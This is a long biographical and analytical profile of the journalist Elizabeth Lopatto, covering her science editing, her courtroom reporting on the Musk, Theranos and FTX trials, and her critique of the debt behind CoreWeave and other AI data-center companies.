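# Elizabeth Lopatto: Her Career in Science and Business Journalism and Her Reporting on AI Companies

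## Who is Elizabeth Lopatto, and how did a science reporter come to cover business?

Elizabeth Lopatto is an American journalist in Oakland, California, who writes about technology and money for the news site The Verge. She covered drug companies, biotechnology and science at Bloomberg News for about seven years, then ran The Verge's science desk before giving up editing to report on business. Since then she has covered the fraud trial that followed the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and, more recently, the borrowing that pays for AI data centers.

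People who follow AI read her mainly for that last subject. Her published biographies mention no work in AI research or policy. She came to the AI companies from science reporting and finance, so she tends to ask who lent the money and whether an executive's account holds up under oath. That background prepares her well to notice a risky loan, but it is less clear that it helps her judge what the next model will be able to do.

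### Before The Verge

Her earliest known work was partly literary. The Computer History Museum's biography of her says she founded the blog of the Kenyon Review, a literary magazine in Ohio, and wrote for Seed, a magazine about science and culture. ScienceWriters' *Elizabeth Lopatto*, a speaker's biography from October 2017, adds Bay Nature, which covers the natural history of the San Francisco Bay Area. Neither biography gives years, so it is unclear how much of this work came before Bloomberg. Some of her literary work overlapped with her time there, since a contributor's note in the Kenyon Review introduced her as a science reporter for Bloomberg News.

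At Bloomberg she covered "pharma, biotech and science" for seven years, according to Talking Biz News, a site that reports on business journalists. She joined The Verge in 2014, so she must have started at Bloomberg around 2007. Bloomberg sells much of its news to traders and investors, who read drug trial results partly for their effect on share prices, so a reporter on that beat was already covering business.

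The record of her individual Bloomberg stories is thin, and the clearest evidence of them is her own recollection. In *Diary of a concussion*, Lopatto (2017) recalled writing for Bloomberg about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, or CTE, after the suicide of the football player Junior Seau. CTE is a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head, and doctors can only diagnose it with certainty after death. She described it as a controversial new diagnosis at the time, and said she had covered concussions while they were a negotiating point for the National Football League. She did not say what her stories had found or whom she had interviewed, so any judgment of their quality would be a guess.

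Her 2017 coverage of the same science is easier to judge. Researchers had just published a study of donated brains in which 99 percent of those from NFL players showed signs of damage. Lopatto reported the figure and pointed out the selection bias, because the families of healthy retired players are probably less likely to donate. She also reported that players with longer careers were more likely to show signs of CTE, a finding the bias affects less because it compares donors with each other. She included the researchers' warning against using the study to estimate how common the disease is. This is ordinary good practice, though plenty of coverage would have reported only the 99 percent figure.

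### The science desk

The Verge already had a science section when Lopatto took over as science editor in 2014. Its first editor had promised in *Introducing Verge Science* (2013) to get readers "really damn excited about science". By the time Lopatto took over, the site was trying to expand beyond gadget coverage. Digiday's *The Verge goes beyond gadgets for mass appeal* put its American audience at 14.8 million people a month, twice the figure of a year earlier, and reported that its editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, wanted it compared with Rolling Stone and Wired more than with other gadget sites. Lesley Pinckney, an advertising executive, told Digiday that a publication that tries to be everything to everyone ends up "looking like USA Today", to which Patel answered that traffic kept going up.

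Lopatto's instructions to freelancers, given through the ScienceWriters conference in October 2015, are the best evidence of how she chose stories. She wanted one-paragraph pitches covering the story, its sourcing, its angle and why it belonged at The Verge. "Tell me what part of your story is new," she wrote, and asked why the site needed to write about the topic now. Most pieces would run about 1,000 words. Features took longer and involved phone calls before anyone signed a contract. She did not want unsolicited drafts, because she had no time to read them.

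Those terms are especially demanding for science journalism. Journals publish new papers every week, and universities send out press releases for many of them, so a writer can always find something that is technically new. Requiring writers to say which part is new, and why it matters this month, rules out much of that material. Asking about sources in the first paragraph also lets the editor see, before commissioning, whether the writer has anyone to talk to besides the scientist who did the work. The instructions were for outsiders, so we can learn less from them about how she ran her own staff.

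Colleagues and the trade press have mostly praised her work as science editor. By 2015 Nieman Lab, Harvard's publication on the future of journalism, was calling her "Headmaster of The Verge Science Academy", as Talking Biz News later recalled. In *As The Verge turns five* (Lichterman, 2016), Patel called her team one of the strongest science teams at any tech site and singled out Loren Grush, who covered space. He was her boss and was promoting a redesign on the site's fifth birthday, so the compliment needs some discounting. His description of the desk's purpose is more useful. He said the site's biggest ideas started in science: Elon Musk's wish to go to Mars was a science story, and exploding batteries were a chemistry story. He also told Lichterman that the tech industry was disrupting "the science of our bodies". A science editor with that brief would spend a good deal of time covering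 companies.

Casey Newton, then the site's Silicon Valley editor, told Ellis (2015), in *This is my next step*, that his team generally didn't cover funding news, earnings reports or enterprise software, with some exceptions. Roush (2015), in *Verge to move beyond tech news coverage*, reprinted the passage for business journalists. Funding and earnings are now close to the center of Lopatto's coverage.

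She kept writing and broadcasting while she edited. She hosted a podcast, Verge ESP, with the culture editor Emily Yoshida. Its episodes, as listed by Chartable, paired the Pluto flyby with a psychologist's research on spoilers, and space telescopes with *Magic Mike*. In September 2015 she joined Patel, Grush and Arielle Duhaime-Ross on *Pacific Time should be illegal* (2015), a science special of The Verge's main podcast, to explain why a technology site covered science. Patel told Lichterman that Lopatto was "dying to take a bunch of ideas from silent film" and use them to put characters into science videos.

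In 2016 Lopatto went out to trap lizards in Los Angeles for a story on using their DNA to tell whether they cross roads, which apparently they don't. The same year, she and Yoshida devoted a podcast episode to the finances of the EpiPen, the injector people carry for severe allergic reactions, and of Frank Ocean's album *Blonde*. It is a small example, but she was examining the finances of a medical product years before she had a business title.

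### Texas Tech, allergy treatments and a bicycle crash

Talking Biz News picked out two investigations Lopatto oversaw as an editor. The better documented one is about Texas Tech University. Science journalist Michael Balter reported it, and The Verge published it in October 2016. In *How to apologize--or not--if you are a department chair*, a post on his own site, Balter (2016) wrote that a young researcher he called "Angie" spent several years trying to get help after she was sexually assaulted at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. Her attacker, a visiting scientist who studied mammals, had done some of his graduate training in Texas Tech's biology department, and Balter traced the man's attitudes to the culture there.

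The strongest evidence was a video of Ronald Chesser, by then the department's chair, giving a speech with slides at Robert Baker's 2015 retirement party. Baker, a well-known bat researcher, had been the visiting scientist's advisor. Balter called Chesser's remarks "extremely sexist". The rest of the evidence was testimony, much of it from people who did not want to be named. One student told The Verge, in *From Texas to the Smithsonian* (2016), that Baker would come into the room and ask for hugs, "but just the girls".

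Chesser had already stepped down pending a university inquiry when the article appeared. In an October 11 letter to the faculty, which Balter published in full, Chesser apologized for what he called misguided jokes. He said the stories in his speech were untrue exaggerations and that, in 35 years of working with Baker, he had never seen Baker treat students disrespectfully.

Balter had asked the university for all complaints of sexual misconduct in the department over 20 years, and it replied that its files back to 1997 contained none. A defender of the department could cite that as exoneration. Balter thought it more likely that people had been afraid to complain, and some of the responses to his post fit that reading. An anonymous commenter, who said she had worked in Baker's lab as an undergraduate in the early 2000s, wrote that others had warned her about him beforehand and that she had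 assumed a complaint would change nothing: "He had too much grant money and too much power." A single anonymous comment is weak evidence, but Chesser lost the chair because of the video, which did not depend on such comments.

A month later, Balter (2016) reported in *Texas Tech biology faculty speak out on sexist remarks caught on video* that the Smithsonian had banned the visiting scientist, who admitted the assault, from its National Museum of Natural History. It is hard to say how much of the investigation's quality is due to Lopatto, because editors commission stories, push for documents and cut drafts, and very little of that work is publicly visible.

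Talking Biz News describes the other investigation only as a story about "pricing scams for allergy treatments," so its findings and effects remain unclear. The subject fits with her earlier and later work on what medicine costs.

Her own best-known science piece from these years is the concussion essay, which The Verge ran in September 2017. A car turned left in front of her bicycle, she hit the brakes too late, and she was unconscious for about 15 minutes. Lopatto had written about brain injuries and edited other people's articles on them, and she uses part of the essay to reassess that work. She had described the symptoms of concussion many times, but during her recovery, she wrote, "I began to understand the poverty of those descriptions."

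The essay alternates between her own experience and what specialists know about concussions. John Leddy, a concussion researcher at the University at Buffalo, explained to her what happens in the brain. It floats in fluid and strikes the inside of the skull, cells stretch and twist, blood vessels leak, and signaling chemicals spill into the spaces between cells. None of this shows up on a CT scan or an MRI, so doctors still diagnose concussion from a checklist of symptoms. Balance and vision suffer most because they depend on many parts of the brain working together. About one patient in five takes weeks or months to recover, and doctors can't reliably tell which ones from the severity of the injury.

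Anxiety and depression are common after a concussion, according to the literature, but Lopatto, a self-described pessimist, spent about a month unable to look at anything but the bright side. She told readers that the experts she interviewed seldom saw this. She also raised the possibility that treatment had caused some of the low mood doctors attributed to the injury. Doctors used to prescribe total rest, and Leddy pointed out that healthy teenagers also become anxious and irritable if someone makes them do nothing for weeks.

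Money matters even in this story. Some football players cheat on the sideline test so they can return to the game. Ben Utecht, a former NFL player, told Lopatto that this was partly due to the sport's culture. She added that NFL contracts were not guaranteed, so a player who sat out might not get paid, and that Utecht had needed arbitration to collect the rest of his 2009 salary. A safety protocol that relies on people reporting their own symptoms will work badly if they lose wages for being honest. She ended by admitting that she had looked for a lesson for weeks and had not found one.

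### Back to reporting

Lopatto was still science editor in October 2017. She later became deputy editor, overseeing science and transportation and, according to her author page, social media. She still held that post in January 2022, when a jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, whose trial Lopatto had covered.

Lopatto returned to full-time reporting, probably in 2022. Talking Biz News announced the move in a notice that now carries no date, and said she would cover "money, the internet and the culture of business". By November 2022, when FTX failed, she was posting about the company's accounts in quick succession. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had given Bloomberg a profit figure of about $350 million. Lopatto wondered whether it was right, and the next day she posted that Reuters had found a different number, $450 million.

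Lopatto explained her move out of management by writing that she "got tired of being an authority figure and went back to blogging". This doesn't explain why she chose to cover business rather than science, but the most likely reason is that she had been writing about both since she worked at Bloomberg. Theranos, for example, was a story that required a reporter to understand both the blood test and the investors.

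Descriptions of Lopatto's beat have shifted a little over the years. In mid-2024 she said she covered how the internet was changing the way people think about money, and listed "cryptocurrency, business, fintech and Elon Musk for some reason." In early 2025 the public radio program Science Friday had her on to explain meme coins after President Trump and the first lady issued their own. The author's note for her 2026 *Diary of a concussion* describes her more broadly as a reporter on "tech, money, and human behavior".

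None of these descriptions mentions AI, which entered her work as another thing people were raising money for. In a short post on her page in 2024, Lopatto noted a lawsuit by two former executives of Northern Data, a German AI data center company, who said it had fired them for warning that it was misrepresenting its finances. In another, she described Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment firm SoftBank, as the man who had funded "WeWork's delusional business plan" and now wanted to invest heavily in AI.

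## What did she learn to look for in the Theranos, FTX and Musk cases?

Lopatto made her name as a business reporter by covering the trials of three technology executives, two of them for fraud, between 2019 and 2023. Trials suit her interests because lawyers show a company's private emails, spreadsheets and even code in court, and the people who wrote them testify under oath. Trials also end in a verdict, so we can compare her views at the time with the jurors' decisions.

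### Musk and the caver

In June 2018 floodwater trapped a boys' soccer team and its coach in a cave in Thailand. Vernon Unsworth, a British caver who knew the cave well, helped with the rescue, and Elon Musk had engineers build a small submarine as a possible backup. Unsworth told CNN that the submarine was a publicity stunt. Musk called him "pedo guy" on Twitter, and Unsworth sued for defamation.

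Lopatto's report from the second day of testimony, *Caver Unsworth testifies he felt 'dirtied' by Musk's 'pedo guy' tweet* (December 2019), opens with her editors asking who had won the day, a question she never answers. She thought the main question in the case was whether "pedo guy" was an insult or a statement of fact, since insults are not defamation. She judged the day's testimony by its relevance to that distinction and complained when it had none. She couldn't see why the leader of the rescue divers was testifying at all.

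The most revealing evidence that day came from Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's family office, the firm that looks after his money. Birchall had hired a supposed private investigator to look into Unsworth, and mostly used the name James Brickhouse when dealing with him. In one email, Birchall told him to start leaking damaging claims about Unsworth to the British press. The claims were false, and the investigator was a con man. He had listed George Soros as a past employer, which Birchall had not checked. Lopatto's hiring tip was to "call the references." She later found the same failure to check among people investing far more money.

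Lopatto became convinced that Unsworth felt humiliated, partly because he looked miserable during Musk's testimony, when his back was to the jury and he had nothing to gain by showing it. But she said she didn't know whom the jurors would believe.

The jury found for Musk that Friday. Lopatto had been right not to predict the winner, but she had focused on the wrong issue. One juror, Carl Shusterman, told BuzzFeed News, in *In Dramatic Victory, Elon Musk Beats "Pedo Guy" Defamation Suit*, that people reading the tweet wouldn't have known whom Musk meant. Lopatto had mentioned Musk's point that he never named Unsworth, but only in passing.

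She has followed Musk ever since. According to the episode summaries in ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of liz lopatto*, she explained his attempt to back out of buying Twitter in July 2022, his takeover that October, and his plan in 2023 to turn the company into an "everything app". In February 2025, when Musk was cutting federal agencies through the Department of Government Efficiency, she argued that the cuts would not slow down anytime soon. Her forecast held for a few months, until Musk left the government at the end of May.

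### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos on the promise of running many blood tests from a finger prick. The company was once valued at as much as $9 billion. In 2015, John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos's own device handled only a handful of the company's tests. Theranos dissolved in 2018, and Holmes's fraud trial began in September 2021. Lopatto sometimes got up at 3 a.m. to be sure of a seat at the trial, according to the public radio program Marketplace, which interviewed her for *With Elizabeth Holmes convicted of fraud* (January 2022).

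Prosecutors had to show that Holmes lied knowingly. Her lawyers argued that the lab director was responsible for the lab and reported to Sunny Balwani, the company's president. In *How Elizabeth Holmes sidelined the real scientists at Theranos* (September 2021), Lopatto checked that defense against emails revealed during testimony by Adam Rosendorff, a former lab director. In May 2014, Rosendorff had told his staff, in capital letters, to run all future tests for a pregnancy hormone on an FDA-approved device, but this didn't happen. In June, Holmes's brother Christian, who dealt with complaints, wrote to her and Balwani that the test was causing "serious complaints and patient issues". She replied that she would talk to her brother and added, "Sunny / this is already handled."

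Lopatto concluded that Holmes knew about the bad tests and was giving Balwani orders. She also noticed that Rosendorff, the lab director, had been left off the email thread and first saw it in court. It is hard to argue that the lab misled Holmes when she kept its director out of a discussion of failing tests.

Her science background helps in this dispatch. She explained that Theranos had done its validation studies on blood from veins because getting enough from fingertips would have meant pricking all of a patient's fingers. Blood from a finger prick is more likely to contain broken red cells, which distort the readings. When some results still looked wrong, the company voided any that fell outside a set range. Rosendorff wrote to Holmes and Balwani that he saw little clinical value in a sodium test that could only report a result when nothing was seriously wrong with the patient.

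A later director, Kingshuk Das, was the main witness in Lopatto's *Elizabeth Holmes hired a bunch of experts so she could ignore them* (November 2021). Theranos machines kept finding prostate-specific antigen in women, most of whom have no prostate. Das assumed the machines were faulty, but Holmes suggested the women had a rare kind of breast cancer. Das eventually voided years of patient results. Lopatto pointed out that he was especially dangerous to the defense because Balwani left soon after he arrived. Das therefore dealt only with Holmes, and she could hardly blame Balwani for what she told Das.

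Theranos's investors had done surprisingly little checking. Lopatto told Marketplace that much of the money came from the family offices of people like the DeVoses, which relied on others, including Silicon Valley investors, to have done the due diligence. She also said the court had spent a lot of time on the difference between the future and the present tense. A founder may say she hopes a machine will run hundreds of tests, which is different from falsely claiming that it already does.

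Her worst forecast came from Holmes's cross-examination. In *Elizabeth Holmes smiles on the stand as her trial nears an end*, Lopatto went through the revenue projections that Theranos had given to different people:

| Year | Firm pricing the stock options | Investors |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about $53 million | $140 million |
| 2016 | $153 million | $990 million |

Either the options were too cheap or the investors had the wrong numbers, and Holmes had no good explanation. But the prosecutor, Robert Leach, moved on without asking who had chosen the different models, or why. Lopatto argued that jurors remember stories, and that only the defense had told one. She left with "the distinct sense that the prosecution had botched a prime opportunity".

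In January 2022, after about 50 hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Holmes on four of 11 counts: three of wire fraud against investors and one of conspiracy to defraud them. It cleared her of defrauding patients and could not agree on three more investor counts. An appeals court later upheld the convictions, The Verge reported. Leach's scattered questioning may have hurt the government's case on the deadlocked counts, but it didn't lose the case. The contradictions Lopatto had listed in the same article probably persuaded the jury more than a good story would have.

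The acquittals are also a little awkward for her coverage, since much of her best reporting was about patients and bad tests. Her explanation to Marketplace was sensible, though it came only after the verdict. She said the patients' testimony was shorter, the judge restricted what they could say, and doctors stood between them and Holmes, whereas investors had talked to Holmes directly and in some cases recorded her.

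When asked, ten months before FTX collapsed, whether the case would change the culture of "fake it till you make it", Lopatto said she didn't think so.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and owned 90 percent of Alameda Research, a trading firm that did business on the exchange. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion of it was gone. Bankman-Fried went on trial in New York in October 2023 on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy.

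The government's first witness, a customer named Marc-Antoine Julliard, had trusted FTX partly because venture capital firms had invested in it, and he assumed they had looked at the books. "Evidently he had not paid attention to the Elizabeth Holmes trial," Lopatto wrote in *Is Sam Bankman-Fried's defense even trying to win?* (October 2023).

Most of that article is about one remark by Mark Cohen, the lead defense lawyer, who told the jury that FTX had no chief risk officer. Lopatto explained that this was a terrible thing to volunteer because managing risk is a large part of a futures exchange's business. The exchange sits between the winners and losers of bets and can't pay the winners unless the losers pay up. She concluded that Bankman-Fried was either stupid, which she thought unlikely, or had left the job empty on purpose. That conclusion was too quick, because a founder can also neglect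 a dull but necessary job because the company is growing fast, which is roughly what Cohen was arguing.

In *The FTX jury suffers through a code review* (October 2023), Lopatto described the testimony of Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder and chief technology officer. When an ordinary customer's bets went bad, FTX's software automatically sold their collateral. On July 31, 2019, an engineer named Nishad Singh added a setting called "allow_negative", which let Alameda's account fall below zero. Bankman-Fried tweeted the same day that Alameda's account was "just like everyone else's". Alameda's credit line eventually reached $65 billion.

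Wang also explained how he had realized that customers' money was involved. Around 2019 or 2020, he found that Alameda had a negative balance of about $200 million on the exchange. FTX had made only $150 million in revenue, so the rest had to come from customers' deposits. He said Bankman-Fried told him to count the value of FTX's own token as well, and he dropped the matter.

FTX also published a partly made-up figure for the insurance fund that was supposed to cover losses when a customer went bust. To update it, the code multiplied the day's trading volume by a random number, divided by a billion and added the result to the previous figure, regardless of how much money was actually in the fund.

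Lopatto wrote that the jury had seen the code but no record of the conversations in which, according to Wang, Bankman-Fried had asked for it. Wang had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence. Lopatto still thought Bankman-Fried must have been involved, because money wasn't Wang's area and Caroline Ellison, whom the defense wanted to blame, was not yet running Alameda in 2019.

Ellison, also Bankman-Fried's former girlfriend, testified that he had directed her to take customer money. Much of her account rested on in-person conversations or automatically deleted messages, so Lopatto expected the defense to do some damage. *How is it still getting worse for Sam Bankman-Fried?* (October 2023) describes Cohen drifting from topic to topic while two jurors appeared to sleep. Then he asked Ellison what an Alameda staff meeting had covered. This allowed the prosecutor, Danielle Sassoon, to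 return to the subject, and the judge let the jury hear a secret recording of the meeting. In the recording, made before FTX's bankruptcy, when she had no plea deal to protect, Ellison told her employees that Alameda had taken customers' money with Bankman-Fried's approval.

Lopatto wrote in the same piece that people had asked her why coverage of the trial was so skewed toward the prosecution. She answered that the prosecution had a strong case and the defense had done almost nothing in response. AP's *Sam Bankman-Fried's lawyer struggles in cross-examination of Caroline Ellison, govt's key witness* similarly called the defense's questioning "meandering". After the defense cross-examined Singh, Lopatto gave it some credit with the headline "Sam Bankman-Fried's defense finally woke up".

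By the end of the trial, she expected a conviction. In *Closing time for Sam Bankman-Fried* (November 2023), she wrote that she now understood why the defense had kept jumping around in time, because in chronological order the evidence showed Bankman-Fried learning things and then lying about them. Her best example was his tweet that FTX's assets were fine, sent four hours after a private chat in which he acknowledged the $8 billion hole. She dated the tweet to November 11, the day FTX went bankrupt, although her article on Wang had correctly dated it to November 7. The mistake doesn't affect her argument.

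The jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts within hours. Lopatto had predicted the verdict correctly, which wasn't difficult, since three of his closest colleagues had pleaded guilty and testified against him.

### Jokes and fairness

Across the three trials, Lopatto was better at interpreting documents than at judging the mood in the courtroom. She was right about what the Theranos emails and the FTX code meant. Her impressions of which lawyer was boring the jury were a poor guide to the Holmes verdict, and in the FTX trial they happened to favor the same side as the documents.

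Those impressions are also largely why people enjoy her work. The blogger Nick Heer, linking to her *Inside the First Day of the Elon Musk Defamation Trial*, called the piece "terrific". Readers arguing about the trial online were more divided. One thought her coverage was the fairest to both sides, while another accused her of taking jabs at Musk and his lawyers, playing down their arguments and ending with a plea for Unsworth.

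The complaint has some merit. Lopatto compared one of Musk's lawyers to a middle school principal, though she was no kinder to Unsworth's side, whose opening statement reminded her of a nervous child in a school play. The FTX trial provides a more serious example. When Cohen blamed Ellison for failing to hedge Alameda's bets, Lopatto asked whether Ellison was supposed to have taken more customer money to pay for the hedge. The question was funny and reasonable, but Cohen was arguing about who was responsible for the losses, and a reader who had only Lopatto's account would learn little about that argument.

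Writing in the first person lets Lopatto tell readers what she couldn't see, such as Bankman-Fried's face during part of Ellison's testimony, or Unsworth on the first day, when a poster board blocked her view. Conventional court reports usually leave this out, so their readers can't tell which observations to discount.

She also drops a theory when her reporting contradicts it. When she looked into the collapse of Vice Media in 2024, she and Nilay Patel assumed that the weak online advertising market had caused it. But an executive told her that the company had been a "fucking clown show", and she made mismanagement the focus of her story.

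### Betting on the news

In 2026, Lopatto applied the same suspicion to prediction markets, an industry that has not yet gone on trial. Kalshi and Polymarket let people bet on future events by buying contracts that pay out if the event happens. A contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability, and the companies want people to treat these estimates as news. Lopatto covered this in her article "Prediction markets want to eat the news".

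When she discussed it on Patel's podcast Decoder in March, Patel said wanting to be a source of news "directly incentivizes insider trading", according to the summary on ivy.fm. People learn something new from a market when its traders know something the public doesn't, and insiders are the most likely to know it. If the companies keep insiders out, they may lose some of the information that makes their prices worth reporting.

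The Columbia Journalism Review described new accounts that made six-figure profits around the American invasion of Venezuela, and a user who made $500,000 by correctly predicting the date of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei's death. Neither case proves that anyone traded on secrets, because when enough people bet, somebody will be right.

Polymarket defends its markets by saying they harness "the wisdom of the crowd" and can answer questions that television cannot. This argument is better than critics tend to allow, because a crowd can weigh public information well even without insiders. Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter about the industry, told CJR that the media could benefit from watching these markets. Publishers seem to agree. CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (April 2026) reported that prediction market companies had been quickly making deals with publishers, but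 doubted that journalism would benefit.

The legal question is whether prediction markets are gambling, which states regulate, or a kind of futures trading, which the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission regulates. A Nevada judge barred Kalshi from the state for at least 14 days because it had no gaming license. In a post collected under *Everything is gambling now*, Lopatto called the order an escalation of a "turf war" between the states and the commission. Minnesota has since become the first state to ban prediction markets outright, and the commission has sued to stop the ban from taking effect.

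## What does she say is wrong with the finances of the AI boom, and has she been right?

Lopatto has made two arguments about the finances of the AI boom. She thinks CoreWeave, a company that rents out data centers full of AI chips, owes more than its business can support and depends on help from Nvidia, which makes the chips. She also doubts that people and businesses will want enough AI to pay for all the data centers. Her case against CoreWeave has held up fairly well, but her doubts about demand have held up badly.

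### A year of reckoning

In *Artificial investment* (2024), which The Verge also titled *2024 is a year of reckoning for AI*, Lopatto argued that business leaders were about to look harder at what they were getting for their money. Investors had been pouring money into generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Much of her evidence came from share prices. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had just reported 13 percent more revenue than a year earlier, and its shares fell more than 7 percent the next day. Microsoft's profit rose by a third, and its shares fell too. Lopatto wrote that investors had been expecting "perfect" results, not just good ones.

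She also reported that businesses were slow to adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and that some seemed to lose interest after the first month. OpenAI's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, but the company was still losing money.

The headline was firmer than the article, in which Lopatto made a prediction that is hard to prove wrong. She wrote that AI might be on its way to paying for itself if businesses found uses that saved them money, and that disillusionment might follow if they didn't.

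When share prices dropped sharply in August 2024, Lopatto posted that investors' fading faith in AI explained at least part of the fall, and reminded readers that she had warned them in February. Although she listed other causes, including three surprising pieces of economic data, she took credit too early. The market recovered within weeks. By the end of the year, Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* cited the industry's plans to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025.

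She was partly right about the mood. The Los Angeles Times' *In 2024, artificial intelligence was all about putting AI tools to work* (2025) described a year in which companies tried to get something useful out of AI "without breaking the bank", which is roughly the scrutiny she had expected. But that scrutiny didn't make them spend less. In February 2025, eleith, a reader who had saved her article, noted that the reckoning did not seem to have come yet (*2024 is a year of reckoning for AI*, 2025).

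### Borrowing against chips

The Verge sent Lopatto to find out whether AI was a bubble, and she reported the results in *I looked into CoreWeave and the abyss gazed back* (November 2025) and in the Decoder episode *The company at the heart of the AI bubble*. She chose CoreWeave because it had recently gone public and had no other business, so its accounts should show what an AI data center earns. She came to think it was too strange to represent the industry. Fortune (2025) had made a similar point when the company went public, noting that most of its revenue came from a single customer.

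CoreWeave mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum before it switched to AI in 2022. It is now the best-known neocloud, a company that mainly rents out data centers full of AI chips. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and CoreWeave said when it went public that all of them came from Nvidia. It borrows money to buy them because it has to pay for them before customers start paying rent.

CoreWeave's innovation was the GPU-backed loan, in which the chips serve as collateral. If the company stops paying, the lender can take the chips, much as a bank can take a house. CoreWeave's first such loan, for $2.3 billion, had an effective interest rate of 15 percent in the third quarter of 2025. A second, for $7.5 billion, cost 10 percent, and a third cost 9 percent. Other neoclouds copied the idea.

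CoreWeave took out the loans through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), which are separate legal entities that hold particular assets and the debt that paid for them. One SPV holds the chips and networking equipment for CoreWeave's work for OpenAI, and the lenders have a claim on that equipment and on the OpenAI contract. Lia Davis, CoreWeave's head of communications, told Lopatto that this arrangement lowers the cost of borrowing. That makes sense, because a lender with a claim on a specific contract has less reason to worry about the rest of the company.

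But the arrangement also makes the debt depend on the customer's payments. The OpenAI loan requires CoreWeave to bill or collect at least 85 percent of the revenue it projected over a three-month period, so one missed payment from OpenAI could put CoreWeave in default. CoreWeave had already broken some terms of its $7.6 billion loan, and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to overlook the breaches.

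SPVs have had a bad reputation since the energy company Enron used them to hide debt. Lopatto brought up Enron but said the main difference was that Enron lied, while CoreWeave's arrangements are in its public filings. May Hen, a fiscal sociologist at Cambridge, told her that CoreWeave's SPVs looked "pretty standard". Lopatto was accusing investors of ignoring what they could read for themselves, whereas Theranos and FTX had hidden what mattered most.

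### Customers who could become rivals

Lopatto concluded that the big technology companies were using CoreWeave for overflow and might drop it once their own data centers were ready. Microsoft, which supplied 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, was building its own data centers and designing its own AI chips. OpenAI had signed contracts worth $22.4 billion, but it was also planning its own data centers and could cancel if CoreWeave repeatedly delivered late. Meta had signed for $14 billion while selling $30 billion in bonds to build its own data centers.

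Lopatto asked CoreWeave how it would compete with its customers if it had to. The company replied that it had long relationships with them, that its performance was the best available, and that the expansion of AI was "not a zero sum game". She told readers, correctly, that this didn't answer her question. Brendan Burke, an industry analyst, gave her a better defense: data centers vary widely in reliability, and CoreWeave could charge more because its engineering was good.

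Nvidia has an even odder relationship with CoreWeave. It sold the company chips, owned about $4 billion of its shares, and bought more when demand for the public offering was weak. Nvidia was also a customer, having agreed to pay $1.3 billion over four years to rent back its own chips. In September 2025 it signed another contract worth $6.3 billion, which many people read as a promise to cover for missing customers. Lopatto described the promise inconsistently. Early in the article she wrote that Nvidia would buy any capacity other customers didn't use, but later she wrote that it would not necessarily buy all of it.

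Lopatto suggested thinking of CoreWeave as a special purpose vehicle (SPV) for Nvidia. In her account, Nvidia invests a dollar, and CoreWeave borrows more from others and buys five dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, so Nvidia gets the sales without owing the debt. Davis rejected this description: "These investments are not circular; they are complementary." Davis also said that Nvidia gave CoreWeave no preferential treatment.

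Lopatto presented the five-dollar figure as an illustration. In *CoreWeave announced $28 billion in deal in 6 days*, vesperosint later put the ratio at about 15 to one by comparing Nvidia's investment with CoreWeave's total planned spending. Both figures probably overstate Nvidia's role, because lenders were also relying on contracts with Microsoft and OpenAI and might have lent a good deal without Nvidia's money.

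### Interest and margins

Lopatto's main worry was that CoreWeave didn't earn enough to cover its interest. In the third quarter of 2025, its operating income (the profit from running the business before interest and taxes) was $51.9 million. It owed $310 million in interest for the same three months, about six times as much. "They have to continue to borrow to pay interest on the last loan," the analyst Gil Luria told Lopatto.

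She also found that CoreWeave looked more profitable than it was. The company reported $1.4 billion in revenue and $369 million in "cost of revenue", which is supposed to cover the direct cost of providing the service. That leaves about $1.03 billion, a margin of about 74 percent. Oracle, which rents out similar chips, was hoping for 30 to 40 percent.

The difference was mostly depreciation, the cost of an asset losing value, which accountants spread over its expected useful life. This is a huge expense for a company that owns billions of dollars' worth of chips, and CoreWeave put most of it under another heading, "technology and infrastructure". When Lopatto added the quarter's $747 million of depreciation to the $369 million, about $284 million was left, a margin of about 20 percent.

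She called this an estimate because Davis had told her that the cost of revenue already included a small fraction of the depreciation. Lopatto may therefore have counted some of it twice, in which case the true margin was slightly higher. Davis wouldn't say why the company sorted its costs this way.

This was good work, though it matters less than it may seem. Operating income is what remains after both kinds of cost, so it is $51.9 million wherever the depreciation is listed. The choice of heading could mislead only a reader who looked at the 74 percent without checking operating income.

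### Why Nvidia might rescue the neoclouds

A month later, in *Chipwrecked* (December 2025), Lopatto turned from CoreWeave to its lenders. People disagreed at the time about how quickly GPUs lose value. Many companies spread the cost of the chips over five or six years, and the investor Michael Burry claimed the largest technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said his chips from 2020 were still fully booked. Lopatto found no consensus and concluded that the question was partly irrelevant, because Nvidia could bail out a neocloud whose chips lost value too fast.

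Nvidia would have good reasons to. If a large neocloud failed, its lenders would seize the chips and sell them cheaply, so Nvidia would lose a customer and have to compete with its own used chips. Something similar happened in 2022, when the price of Bitcoin collapsed. Mining machines lost 85 percent of their value in a year, lenders got stuck with them, and Nvidia had more than $1 billion in unsold inventory. Neoclouds also make Nvidia less dependent on a few giant buyers, several of which are designing chips to replace Nvidia's.

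The analyst Jay Goldberg thought the support had already started. Nvidia had disclosed $26 billion in commitments to buy cloud services, and he suspected much of this was really a guarantee for neoclouds. Lopatto presented this as his interpretation. Nvidia said the money was for research and its own cloud products.

Nvidia can afford to rescue the neoclouds only while its own business is healthy. If demand for its chips fell, the neoclouds would need help just when Nvidia was least able to give it.

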